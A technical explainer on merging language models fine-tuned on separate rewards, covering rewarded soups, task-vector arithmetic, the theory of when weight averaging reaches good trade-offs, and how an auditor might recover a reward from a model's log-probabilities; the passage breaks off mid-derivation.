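# Averaging the weights of language models fine-tuned on separate rewards

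## How separately trained weight changes are combined, and what a record of the objective would be

A language model generates text from a prompt using several billion numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A long first stage, pre-training, adjusts the weights until the model predicts ordinary text well. Developers then fine-tune the model in shorter stages, adjusting the same weights so that it follows instructions or writes in the way they prefer. Weight averaging, a form of model merging, combines several fine-tuned copies of one model by taking a weighted mean of the copies' values for each weight. The result is a single model of the original size that takes no more computation to run than any one of the copies.

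Developers can average the weights of model copies that they trained on different rewards, a reward being a score for how good an output is. After training is over, a user can still adjust how much each reward influences the model by changing the mixing proportions. Unusually, the method also produces a separate set of weight changes for each reward. Developers normally have no easy way to tell which part of a model's training gave it a particular habit. Keeping the sets separate might help them find out, but averaging the sets might remove that benefit.

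### Two rewards for one summary

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, to summarise Reuters news stories in one sentence. They started with a copy that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions using Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. From this copy they ran two independent trainings, one rewarding the completeness of a summary and the other its faithfulness to the article. In both, the summaries were scored by a reward model, a second neural network that takes an output and returns a number. Developers usually train reward models on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

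The model under training goes by the name of policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that summaries with high scores become more probable. Rame and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each such shift small. Without a further restraint the process tends to end in text that the reward model overrates and people dislike, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The training then maximises

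E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the policy's output, R the reward, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of straying. Rame and colleagues list a KL value of 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for their other language tasks. The penalty restrains what the policy writes. It puts no direct limit on how far the weights travel, although it is the weights that somebody will later average.

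Two finished models, θ₁ trained for completeness and θ₂ for faithfulness, were combined as (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂ for eleven values of λ from 0 to 1. The paper prints what each mixture wrote about one story, on vigilante mobs in Malawi who hunted supposed vampires. The completeness model produced a long, unfinished sentence about the killings and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The faithfulness model produced nine words on panic and death. The mixtures' outputs stay grammatical and generally get shorter as λ rises.

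A death toll of nine appears only in the summaries at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and arrests appear at every setting from 0.5 to 0.9. Oddly, neither of the two original models mentions the toll or the arrests. This is only one story, and chance in sampling might explain some of the pattern. Still, comparing the sentences would not show which reward had put the arrests into the summary.

### The shared start and the delta

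Write θ₀ for the weights of the instruction-following copy from which both trainings set out. This checkpoint is the *shared start*. Subtracting it from the weights of a finished model gives that model's *delta*, which much of the literature calls a task vector:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The merged model is the shared start plus a weighted sum of the deltas, where each coefficient λᵢ says how much of delta i goes in:

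θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ τᵢ

This form, with a separate coefficient for each delta, appears in a theoretical paper, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), and in Song and Zheng's survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The models must have the same architecture, or the positions of their weights would not correspond.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the shared start, 0.62 in the completeness model and 0.48 in the faithfulness model. Its deltas are +0.12 and −0.02. With both coefficients at one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.55, which is also the average of 0.62 and 0.48. The two calculations agree whenever the coefficients add up to one, because the formula then reduces to Σ λᵢ θᵢ and the shared start cancels out. Setting both coefficients to 1 adds both deltas in full, so the merged model is θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀ and the weight in the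 example is 0.60. Computing this requires the shared start as well as the two finished models.

A delta from ordinary fine-tuning is as large as the model. Rame and colleagues avoided this by training low-rank adapters, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns, B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The rank r is small; in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) it is 8. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the adapter then holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. A developer can therefore store one delta per reward in little space.

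An adapter's weight change is the matrix product BA, so an equal mixture of two rewards should contain ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂. A developer who averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplies the averages, gets ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) instead. The terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ combine matrices from different adapters that were never trained together.

### Soups and arithmetic

Three lines of work use this formula, and they differ in what varies from one training run to the next.

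In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on the ImageNet classification benchmark. The objective stayed the same, but each run used randomly chosen settings, such as learning rate, number of epochs and data augmentation. Common practice would be to keep the best model and discard the rest. A uniform soup instead averages all 72 with equal coefficients. A greedy soup ranks the models on held-out data, then goes down the list and keeps each one only if adding it to the average doesn't lower the held-out score. This selection matters because a few bad runs can make the average worse. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. Since all the models were trained on the same objective, nobody needs to ask which objective a behaviour came from.

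In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pre-trained model separately on several tasks and treated the weight changes, or deltas, as vectors to add and subtract. Adding deltas gives a model that handles several tasks, while subtracting one weakens the corresponding behaviour. They also combined deltas by analogy. To judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp reviews, they took the delta for Amazon sentiment, added the delta from language modelling on Yelp text and subtracted the delta from language modelling on Amazon text. They chose the scale by testing on held-out data, usually with a single scaling factor λ for the whole sum, and the coefficients did not have to add up to one.

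The training runs in a rewarded soup differ only in their reward. Rame and colleagues describe three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes N models from the same starting model, one for each of N rewards. Second, without further training, the developer draws many sets of non-negative coefficients that add up to one, builds the merged model for each set, and keeps the one that scores highest on validation examples according to what the user wants. If the user can state how much each reward should count, the developer can use those numbers as the coefficients instead. Finally, the developer runs the chosen model like any other.

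"Rewarded Soups" takes its name from model soups but distinguishes the two methods. It found that in image captioning, averaging several runs trained on the same reward mostly reduces the variance between runs and covers only a small part of the range of trade-offs. The paper also tested coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 in captioning, and suggests from the results that a negative coefficient can deliberately lower a reward, much as in task arithmetic.

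### Mixing before the weights change

The older way to serve several rewards is scalarised training, which Rame and colleagues call MORL, for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The developer fixes the weights μᵢ first and trains one model on the single reward Σ μᵢRᵢ. Both methods aim at the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot gain on one reward without losing on another. Scalarised training reaches one point on the front per run, so eleven trade-offs between completeness and faithfulness require eleven runs, and a user whose preference falls between two of them must accept a nearby model or have a twelfth trained. The rewarded soup needs two runs, after which any setting of λ can be evaluated without further training. Whether its models are as good as the scalarised ones depends on how the trained weights lie relative to one another, and the main condition is that the runs start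 from the same weights.

When the rewards are combined also affects which weight changes can be inspected later. In a scalarised run, both rewards act on every update, and each update after the first starts from weights that both have already changed. The run produces one delta. No separate delta for completeness ever existed, so later analysis cannot recover one. The rewarded soup starts with two deltas and mixes them at the end, so the developer can keep the originals.

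### Three grades of record

Here, a *record of the objective* means information that shows which reward produced a given behaviour. A folder with one delta per reward may provide this information to three different degrees.

The lowest level of record is a label stating which reward trained the file. A label takes almost no work to make, but it depends entirely on honest bookkeeping. It is also less informative than its wording suggests. In the summary experiment, the "completeness" reward was an open-source model built to reproduce earlier work on human preferences between summaries, and Rame and colleagues describe its focus as completeness. People who compare summaries may also reward fluency or length, and those preferences would shape the weight change too. The labels for the Stack Exchange experiment are even less informative, because its two reward models both judge whether an answer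 is adequate and differ only in architecture and training procedure.

A delta supplies a *causal record* if adding it produces a behaviour or subtracting it removes that behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues tested this using ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs counted as toxic. Subtracting the resulting delta from the original model lowered its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little damage to its ability to predict text. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%. This control is essential because any large enough change to the weights will affect how a model behaves. The result links toxicity to that delta, although nobody examined what the delta contains.

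A record is *legible* if an investigator can read the delta's content without its training data. Suppose an adapter file has lost its name. The investigator has the file and the shared start, and can run the model with and without the adapter, but she has neither the prompts nor the reward model from the training. The record is legible if she can still conclude that the adapter makes summaries drop claims the article does not support. Her conclusion is a hypothesis, and the add-and-remove test is the natural way to check it. A file can also have a correct label and a strong, repeatable effect without being legible, because its millions of numbers remain opaque.

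### Two meanings of erasure

Researchers who worry that averaging erases something may have either of two losses in mind.

A behaviour learned in fine-tuning can disappear when the deltas are combined. If completeness training moved a weight up by 0.12 and faithfulness training moved it down by 0.12, equal coefficients return it to its starting value. Song and Zheng call such clashes sign conflicts and list them among the causes of interference, the loss of one delta's effect because another is present. A behaviour can also be weaker in the merged model without interference, because a coefficient of one half halves the delta whatever else is in the mixture. Interference is only the difference between the shared starting model plus half the completeness delta and that same model with half the faithfulness delta added.

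The other loss leaves the behaviour in place but makes it impossible to tell from the merged weights alone where it came from. In the numerical example, the merged weight is 0.05 above the shared start. With equal coefficients, deltas of +0.12 and −0.02 produce that result, but so do +0.05 and +0.05, or any other pair with the same sum. Telling these pairs apart requires *side information*, meaning anything kept besides the merged weights, such as the original deltas or the coefficients. With two rewards, a developer who has kept the shared start, both coefficients and one delta can work out the other by subtraction, up to rounding. Someone who downloads only the merged model has the value 0.55 and can't separate it into the shared start and the two deltas.

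Merged models are usually tested by scoring their outputs on each reward. This can detect the first loss but not the second, because a model whose summaries are complete and faithful gets the same scores whether or not anyone can still tell which training produced those qualities.

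## When averaging weights trades off rewards: the theory

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good models could easily produce a bad one. Rame and colleagues base the rewarded soup on two working hypotheses under which this does not happen. They test both experimentally and prove that both hold approximately in a simplified setting.

### Connectivity and Pareto optimality

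Take N models fine-tuned from one shared start, θ₁ on reward R₁, θ₂ on reward R₂ and so on, and write R_k(θ) for the average score of model θ on reward k. The first hypothesis is linear mode connectivity. Earlier work defined this property for a single measure, such as accuracy, and Rame and colleagues require it of every reward at once. For every k, and for all non-negative coefficients that add up to one,

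R_k(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ R_k(θᵢ)

If the completeness model scores 10 on completeness and the faithfulness model scores 4, their equal mixture must score at least 7. This requirement is weak, since a mixture that scores 7 is still three points below the completeness model. Any reward that is a concave function of the weights, shaped like one smooth hill, meets it.

The other, much stronger hypothesis is that the merged models {Σ λᵢθᵢ} form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some merged model has those scores. This compares the merged models with every model that training could produce. Nobody knows the true front for a large language model, so Rame and colleagues define it relative to a fixed training procedure and use scalarised runs as the reference. A merged model that matches those runs could still score worse than a model trained with a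 better procedure.

They show in Lemma 1 that if the Pareto hypothesis holds, some merged model is the best possible model for a user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, Σ μᵢRᵢ. To prove this, take a model that maximises the weighted sum. Any model that beat it on every reward would have a higher sum, so no such model exists. The maximiser therefore lies on the Pareto front, and by hypothesis some merged model has the same scores.

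The lemma does not give the coefficients, and λᵢ need not equal μᵢ. It also does not help a user who cares about a quality that none of the rewards measures. Its conclusion follows mostly from its premise, the Pareto hypothesis, so the interesting question is when that hypothesis is true.

### Quadratic rewards

Close to a trained model, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the reward by a quadratic function of the weights. What matters then is curvature, or how steeply the reward falls as the weights move away from its maximum. Rame and colleagues start with rewards whose curvature is the same in every direction:

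Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The number ηᵢ is the curvature of reward i, and θᵢ is both the trained model and the point where the reward peaks. Setting the derivative of Σ μᵢRᵢ to zero gives the user's ideal weights:

θ̂ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ

This is a weighted average of the trained models, so a rewarded soup can reach the optimum exactly, but its coefficients must be proportional to μᵢηᵢ. If R₁ is four times as sharply curved as R₂, a user who values the two equally needs coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, so using the user's preferences as the coefficients would miss the optimum.

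In a more realistic version each weight has its own curvature. Rame and colleagues treat two rewards and assume that their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, are diagonal, or at least become diagonal in the same set of axes. Let μ be the user's weight on R₂, and let η₁ʲ and η₂ʲ be the two curvatures along weight j. The ideal value of weight j lies between its values in the two trained models, at the mixing coefficient

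λ̂ʲ = μη₂ʲ / ((1 − μ)η₁ʲ + μη₂ʲ)

Every weight has its own ideal coefficient, but the soup applies a single λ to all of them. Lemma 3 bounds the resulting loss. Let M be the largest ratio between the two curvatures on any one weight. Let Δ be the number of points that a reward loses when the other reward's model replaces its own, and suppose that Δ is the same for both. The user's loss is then at most

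μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M) · Δ

When M = 1, the loss is zero. At equal preferences, the bound is 2.8% of Δ for M = 2 and 16.7% for M = 10, and it never exceeds 25%.

These guarantees assume that each run reached the peak of its own reward. Real runs usually don't reach it, because they stop early and subtract a KL penalty. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a paper on models that generate driving scenarios, relaxes the quadratic assumption. It bounds the loss for any reward whose curvature stays between two positive limits near the trained models.

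### A merge that is worse than no training

A model with only two weights, x and y, is enough to separate the hypotheses. Let the rewards be

R₁ = −[(x − 1)² + 4y²]
R₂ = −[4x² + (y − 1)²]

and let the shared start be (0, 0). Training on R₁ alone leads to (1, 0), and training on R₂ alone leads to (0, 1).

| Model | Weights (x, y) | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Trained on R₁ | (1, 0) | 0 | −5 |
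| Trained on R₂ | (0, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Start plus 0.2 of each delta | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The trained models average −2.5 on each reward and the midpoint scores −1.25, so the connectivity hypothesis holds there by a margin of 1.25. It also holds along the whole line. On R₁, a merge with coefficient λ scores −5λ², and the required minimum is −5λ.

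The Pareto hypothesis fails, because (0.2, 0.2) beats the midpoint on both rewards. Lowering x and y by the same small amount would improve both rewards for every merge strictly between the two trained models. The shared start also beats the midpoint, so a user with equal preferences would be better off with the starting model than with the merge. An evaluator who checked only for linear mode connectivity would have accepted this merge.

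Each delta lowers the other reward far more than that reward's own delta raises it. Raising x to 1 raises R₁ by one point and lowers R₂ by four, and y behaves the same way with the rewards swapped. The best compromise for each weight is 0.2. The average keeps half of each delta, which is too much, and it cannot shrink both at once because its coefficients must add up to one. Here M is 4 and Δ is 5, so the bound in Lemma 3 is 0.45, which is exactly the distance between −0.80 and −1.25. The bound is only 9% of Δ, but it is more than twice 0.20, the most that any training could gain on both rewards equally.

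Using a coefficient of 0.2 for each delta fixes the merge. Because the coefficients add up to 0.4 rather than 1, the developer needs the shared starting weights to compute it. The fix is perfect only because combinations of two deltas can reach every point in a two-dimensional model. In a model with billions of weights, they reach only a tiny fraction of the possible settings, and the best compromise may lie outside it. But the developer can still test smaller coefficients on validation prompts without more training. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each weight its own coefficient, based on an estimate of its curvature, but that estimate is difficult to compute for billions of weights.

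Another remedy is to train each model on a mixture of the rewards, as *Bone Soups* (2025) proposes. The paper argues that merging single-reward models according to the user's preferences does not reliably come close to the optimum. In the two-weight example, suppose one model trains on 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂ and the other on 0.2R₁ + 0.8R₂. Their average is about (0.28, 0.28) and scores about −0.83 on each reward, close to the best possible −0.80.

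*Merge and Guide* (2025) proves a theorem that favours averaging models trained on mixed rewards over averaging single-reward models, when each reward has the same curvature in every direction. In that setting, the advantage must come from the choice of coefficients, because the optimum already lies on the line between the single-reward models. With mixed training, as in a scalarised run, both rewards shape each delta, so a delta can no longer be labelled with a single reward such as "completeness".

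### Why a shared start and small deltas help

For small changes to the weights, a network is nearly linear. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for prompt x. A first-order expansion around the shared start gives

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ λᵢ τᵢᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. In this approximation, the effects of the deltas add up, each in proportion to its coefficient. The terms that the expansion leaves out contain the interactions between deltas and shrink with the square of the deltas' size.

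Rame and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare averaged weights with averaged predictions. They expand the outputs of θ₁ and θ₂ around the merged model θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. When they take the weighted average of the two expansions, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

(1 − λ)f(x; θ₁) + λf(x; θ₂) = f(x; θ_λ) + a remainder of order ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

A network with a single weight w and output w² illustrates how fast the remainder grows. For two models with weights 0.9 and 1.1, the average weight gives an output of 1.00, while the average output is 1.01. For weights 0 and 2, the average weight gives 1 and the average output is 2. Making the distance between the models ten times larger makes the discrepancy a hundred times larger.

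The approximation supports the connectivity hypothesis more than the Pareto hypothesis. Suppose f gives the probability of each complete answer. Averaging the probabilities of two models is then equivalent to choosing one of them at random for each prompt, so the expected score on each reward is exactly the average of the two models' scores. That is the minimum the connectivity hypothesis requires, but it does not guarantee that the mixture is the best available compromise.

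Even when large deltas produce a bad merge, smaller ones can produce a merge that improves on the shared start. If training in the two-weight example had stopped at (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), the average would be (0.1, 0.1), which scores −0.85 on each reward, better than the shared start.

The shared start also matters because very different weights can compute the same function. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from self-attention, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each token draws on the others. Self-attention depends on the product of two sets of weights, the queries and the keys. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, just as 2 × 3 equals −2 × −3. But averaging the original weights with the reversed ones makes both sets zero, so the product is zero too. Shi and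 colleagues took two T5-Large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality, and reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of them. The altered model behaved as before, but merging it with the other model gave noticeably worse results than merging the original.

Fine-tuning from a shared start would rarely flip whole matrices in this way. Even so, starting from identical weights does not always make interpolation work. *LEMUR* (2026) describes two policies trained from the same initial weights to control a simulated running robot. One policy's reward model came from a teacher who weighted two goals 60 to 40, and the other's from a teacher who weighted them 40 to 60. Although the teachers' preferences were nearly the same, interpolating between the policies did not give adequate compromises. The paper attributes this to the policies no longer lying in one linearly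 connected region.

That fits Rame and colleagues' view that fine-tuning should start from a pre-trained model, because pre-training keeps the later runs from drifting apart. They also expect problems when rewards directly oppose each other. Such rewards push the models further apart in weight space and are likely to raise the curvature ratio M, which loosens the bound.

### The KL penalty and a counterexample

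The quadratic analysis works with the weights alone. Shi and colleagues start instead from the probabilities of the answers and include the KL penalty. If training on reward Rᵢ succeeds fully, the resulting policy is

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(Rᵢ(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Read in the other direction, the formula gives the reward from the policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting the weighted reward Σ μᵢRᵢ gives the policy that a scalarised run should ideally produce:

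π*(y|x) ∝ Π πᵢ(y|x)^μᵢ

So the ideal compromise multiplies the separate models' probabilities, each raised to the power of the user's preference for that model's reward. Equivalently, it averages their logarithms, weighted by those preferences. Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, runs all the models and mixes their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Mixing token by token only approximates the formula for whole answers, and the user has to keep every model loaded. If averaging weights had the same effect as averaging logits, a rewarded soup would give the same policy while running only one model.

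If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights exactly averages their logits, because the logits are a linear function of the weights that differ. Near the shared start, the expansion, with f now standing for the logits, shows that this holds approximately for other models too. This is a better argument for rewarded soups than the one from averaged probabilities, because averaged logits are close to the ideal compromise.

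Shi and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, for some preferences, the weights of the optimal policy may not equal any average Σ λᵢθᵢ with non-negative coefficients that add up to one. This can happen with the KL penalty and with most other penalties in the same mathematical family, the f-divergences.

The counterexample for KL has three possible answers and three rewards. Reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the others. The starting policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 1. The network has two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In trained model i, one weight in each layer is 1 and all the others are 0. Answer i then gets a score of 1 and the other answers get 0, which gives probabilities of about 58%, 21% and 21%. Each model is optimal for its own reward.

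Averaging the three models with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ puts λᵢ in both layers. The output multiplies the layers together, so the answers receive scores of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². For a user who gives the rewards weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal policy scores the second answer 1/3 above the first and the third answer 2/3 above the first. The smallest coefficients that achieve this are 0, √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 and √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. They add up to 1.39, but the coefficients of a true average must add up to 1, so no true average can match the ideal policy.

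For this user, coefficients of about 0, 0.3 and 0.7 still achieve 88% of the attainable gain over the starting policy, counting both the reward and the KL penalty. Using the preferences themselves as coefficients achieves 87%. If the shared start has all its weights at zero, which gives the uniform policy, the coefficients that add up to 1.39 recover the optimum exactly. As in the two-weight example, the failure comes from requiring the coefficients to add up to one, though here the deltas need to be larger instead of smaller.

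The theorem proves that a counterexample exists. That is enough to refute a claim about all networks and all preferences, but it doesn't show how often averaging fails or how much reward it usually loses. Shi and colleagues also choose the trained weights by hand. Gradient training from all-zero weights would never find them, because every gradient in this network is zero there. The counterexample therefore does not represent a model that moves a short distance from a well-trained start. Fronts measured on real models can look much better, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that interpolating between two code-writing models reproduced a trade-off that had otherwise taken a series of training runs.

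Shi and colleagues are right that parameter merging lacks a general guarantee. They also warn that even when some average is optimal, finding its coefficients from the user's preferences can be complicated, which is probably the more useful point in practice. The same difficulty arises in the quadratic case, where the best coefficients depend on curvatures that the user does not know.

### Weight disentanglement assumes different inputs

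Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the first-order expansion was enough to explain why separate deltas can coexist. They fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP on eight classification tasks and added all eight deltas to the pre-trained model. In the smallest version, this raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. When they put the same deltas into the linear approximation of the network, accuracy reached only 57.1%. Merging therefore also relies on non-linear effects, at least in these image classifiers. The linear version kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy, 81.9% against 76.5%, which suggests that its deltas interfered less with one another.

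Their alternative condition is weight disentanglement. Suppose that task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, and that no input belongs to two tasks. The model is disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ
f(x; θ₀ + Σ λₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside all the Dₜ

Given a photograph of a car, the merged model should behave as if it contained only the delta for cars and not the one for handwritten digits. This does not require the network to be linear.

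Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from the condition with a disentanglement error. For two tasks, the error adds up how often the merged model's prediction differs from the prediction with only that task's delta applied. In CLIP, the error was small near the shared starting weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. They also found that disentanglement comes from pre-training, since randomly initialised networks lack it. This further supports making small changes to a pre-trained model.

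A rewarded soup, however, usually breaks the assumption about inputs. The completeness and faithfulness models from the Reuters experiment summarise the same articles, so D₁ and D₂ are the same set. The condition would then require the merged model to match both the model with only τ₁ and the model with only τ₂ on every shared prompt, whatever the coefficients. If λ₂ is zero, for example, θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ would have to behave exactly like θ₀ on these prompts. The condition can therefore hold on shared prompts only if training did not change the model's behaviour on them.

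Later work has the same restriction. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the first-order approximation, disentanglement means that one task's delta has no effect on the other task's inputs. Models that use separate internal features for separate tasks have this property, but it is not guaranteed when tasks share features. Two rewards for summaries of the same article are likely to share many features, since both depend on the model's reading of the article.

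Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to language models in *DivMerge*, again with inputs that don't overlap. They choose coefficients that minimise the total difference between the merged model and each specialist on that specialist's own inputs, and prove that this total can be zero only with disentanglement. When two specialists are trained on the same prompts for different rewards, the total cannot reach zero, because the merged model would have to match both and they disagree, which is the reason for merging them.

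For rewards, a more suitable condition would let both deltas affect the same prompt and require only that their effects add up:

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) − f(x; θ₀) = [f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁) − f(x; θ₀)] + [f(x; θ₀ + λ₂τ₂) − f(x; θ₀)]

If f stands for the logits, this holds to first order near the shared start. It would mean the faithfulness delta has the same effect on a summary's logits whether or not the completeness delta is present. A developer who has kept the deltas can test this by running four models on the same prompts and preceding words: the shared start, the start with each delta alone, and the start with both.

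## What the separate models and their average can reveal about the rewards: the theory

If the label on a delta is missing or wrong, somebody might still work out the reward from the trained model. The KL penalty makes this possible in principle. Turned round, the formula for the ideal policy gives the reward, with Zᵢ(x) standing for the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one:

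Rᵢ(x, y) = β log(πᵢ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Zᵢ(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this equation to train language models on people's choices between answers without first training a reward model. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a finished model, can use it to calculate the reward without examining the delta. She needs the shared start and a reward-specific model, which is a model trained from that start on one reward only. She runs both on the same prompt and answer, then subtracts the shared start's log-probability from the reward-specific model's. Multiplied by β, this log-ratio is the reward, apart from the equation's last term.

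### What the log-ratio leaves out

The last term depends on the prompt but not the answer. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it cancels when the auditor compares two answers to the same prompt. If β is 0.2 and training tripled the probability of one summary and halved that of another, the first summary's reward is higher than the second's by 0.2 × (log 3 + log 2), or about 0.36.

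The auditor cannot compare rewards between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, taking 100 points off every summary of one news story would not change the trained model. If the auditor doesn't know β, she also can't recover the scale of the reward and can only say that one gap between rewards is, for instance, twice as large as another.

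She also can't tell which word earned the points. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) analyses models that learned from example answers and splits each token's log-probability into the task reward plus a change in a "potential", which is roughly how promising the text looks so far. Over a whole answer these changes cancel, except for the potential at the beginning, which again depends only on the prompt, so the total is meaningful even where the token-by-token scores are not.

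The readout also produces only numbers, not a description of the reward. To find out whether a reward penalises unsupported claims, the auditor has to write pairs of summaries that differ in that respect and compare their scores. The reward-specific model is therefore only partly legible, because the auditor learns only about the differences they think to test.

### What imperfect training does to the readout

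In practice, training stops before the optimum, so the log-ratio scores answers by the reward for which the unfinished model would be optimal, rather than the reward used in training. For example, suppose β = 1, the shared starting model gives answers A and B a probability of one half each, and the reward favours A by 2. The optimal model would choose A 88% of the time. If training stops when the model chooses A 73% of the time, the log-ratios of the two answers differ by only 1. A model fully trained on a reward that favours A by 1 would give the same result. The log-ratio still ranks the answers correctly if training has closed every gap by the same fraction, but this is not guaranteed.

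Let L be the largest difference, over all answers, between a model's log-probability and the ideal one. A comparison of two answers can then be wrong by up to 2βL. Shi and colleagues show that the loss from mixing the log-probabilities of imperfect models is at most 2e^C · L, where C limits the KL divergence of the models from the shared start. They point out that developers usually stop training early, which keeps C small. But stopping early also leaves the model further from its optimum, which raises L. Long answers can raise L too, since an error of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens if all the errors have the same sign.

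Another difficulty is that the reward model scores only the answers sampled during training. Training also changes the log-ratios of other answers, because they depend on the same weights.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well log-ratios judge unfamiliar answers. They trained each of six language models twice on the same preference data, once with an added layer that outputs the score, as in an ordinary reward model, and once with the log-ratio as the score. The log-ratio did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. Their explanation is that log-ratios depend heavily on the particular tokens, so training that raises one answer's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*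 (2024) had already found that log-ratios consistently did worse than explicitly trained reward models. An auditor should therefore score several wordings of a claim before concluding anything about its content.

Log-ratios can also contain information that never appears in a model's own writing. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, the log-ratio ranked the correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never wrote a correct route.

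These experiments compare ways of learning preferences. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to the auditor's problem. They tried to recover known rewards after reinforcement learning on Llama-2-7B, using five reward models one at a time. Their method needs only samples of text. A separate network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. If the policy has the ideal form, the best scoring function equals the reward, up to its scale and the prompt-only term.

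The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two disagreed on about one pair of answers in seven. Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new models' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained models, where 50% would mean no difference. So the readout can work on real models with a single reward. An error on one pair in seven would matter more to an auditor trying to separate two rewards that agree on most pairs, like the two answer-quality rewards in the Stack Exchange experiment.

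The formula for recovering the rewards also depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the resulting policy differs fundamentally from the exponential form behind the log-ratio. In groups of two, for example, the normalised values are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, whether the original gap was 0.1 or 10. The auditor would therefore need another formula, and with groups of two, the size of the gap, which is part of what she wants to recover, never reached the model.

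### A mixture gives only the weighted sum

Suppose now that the auditor has no reward-specific models, only their combination. Mixing the models' log-probabilities in proportion to the user's preferences μᵢ gives the ideal policy π* for the weighted reward. Applying the readout to this policy gives

β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = Σ μᵢRᵢ(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The right-hand side contains the rewards only as a sum. With two answers, β = 1, an even start and equal preferences, very different pairs of rewards lead to the same mixture:

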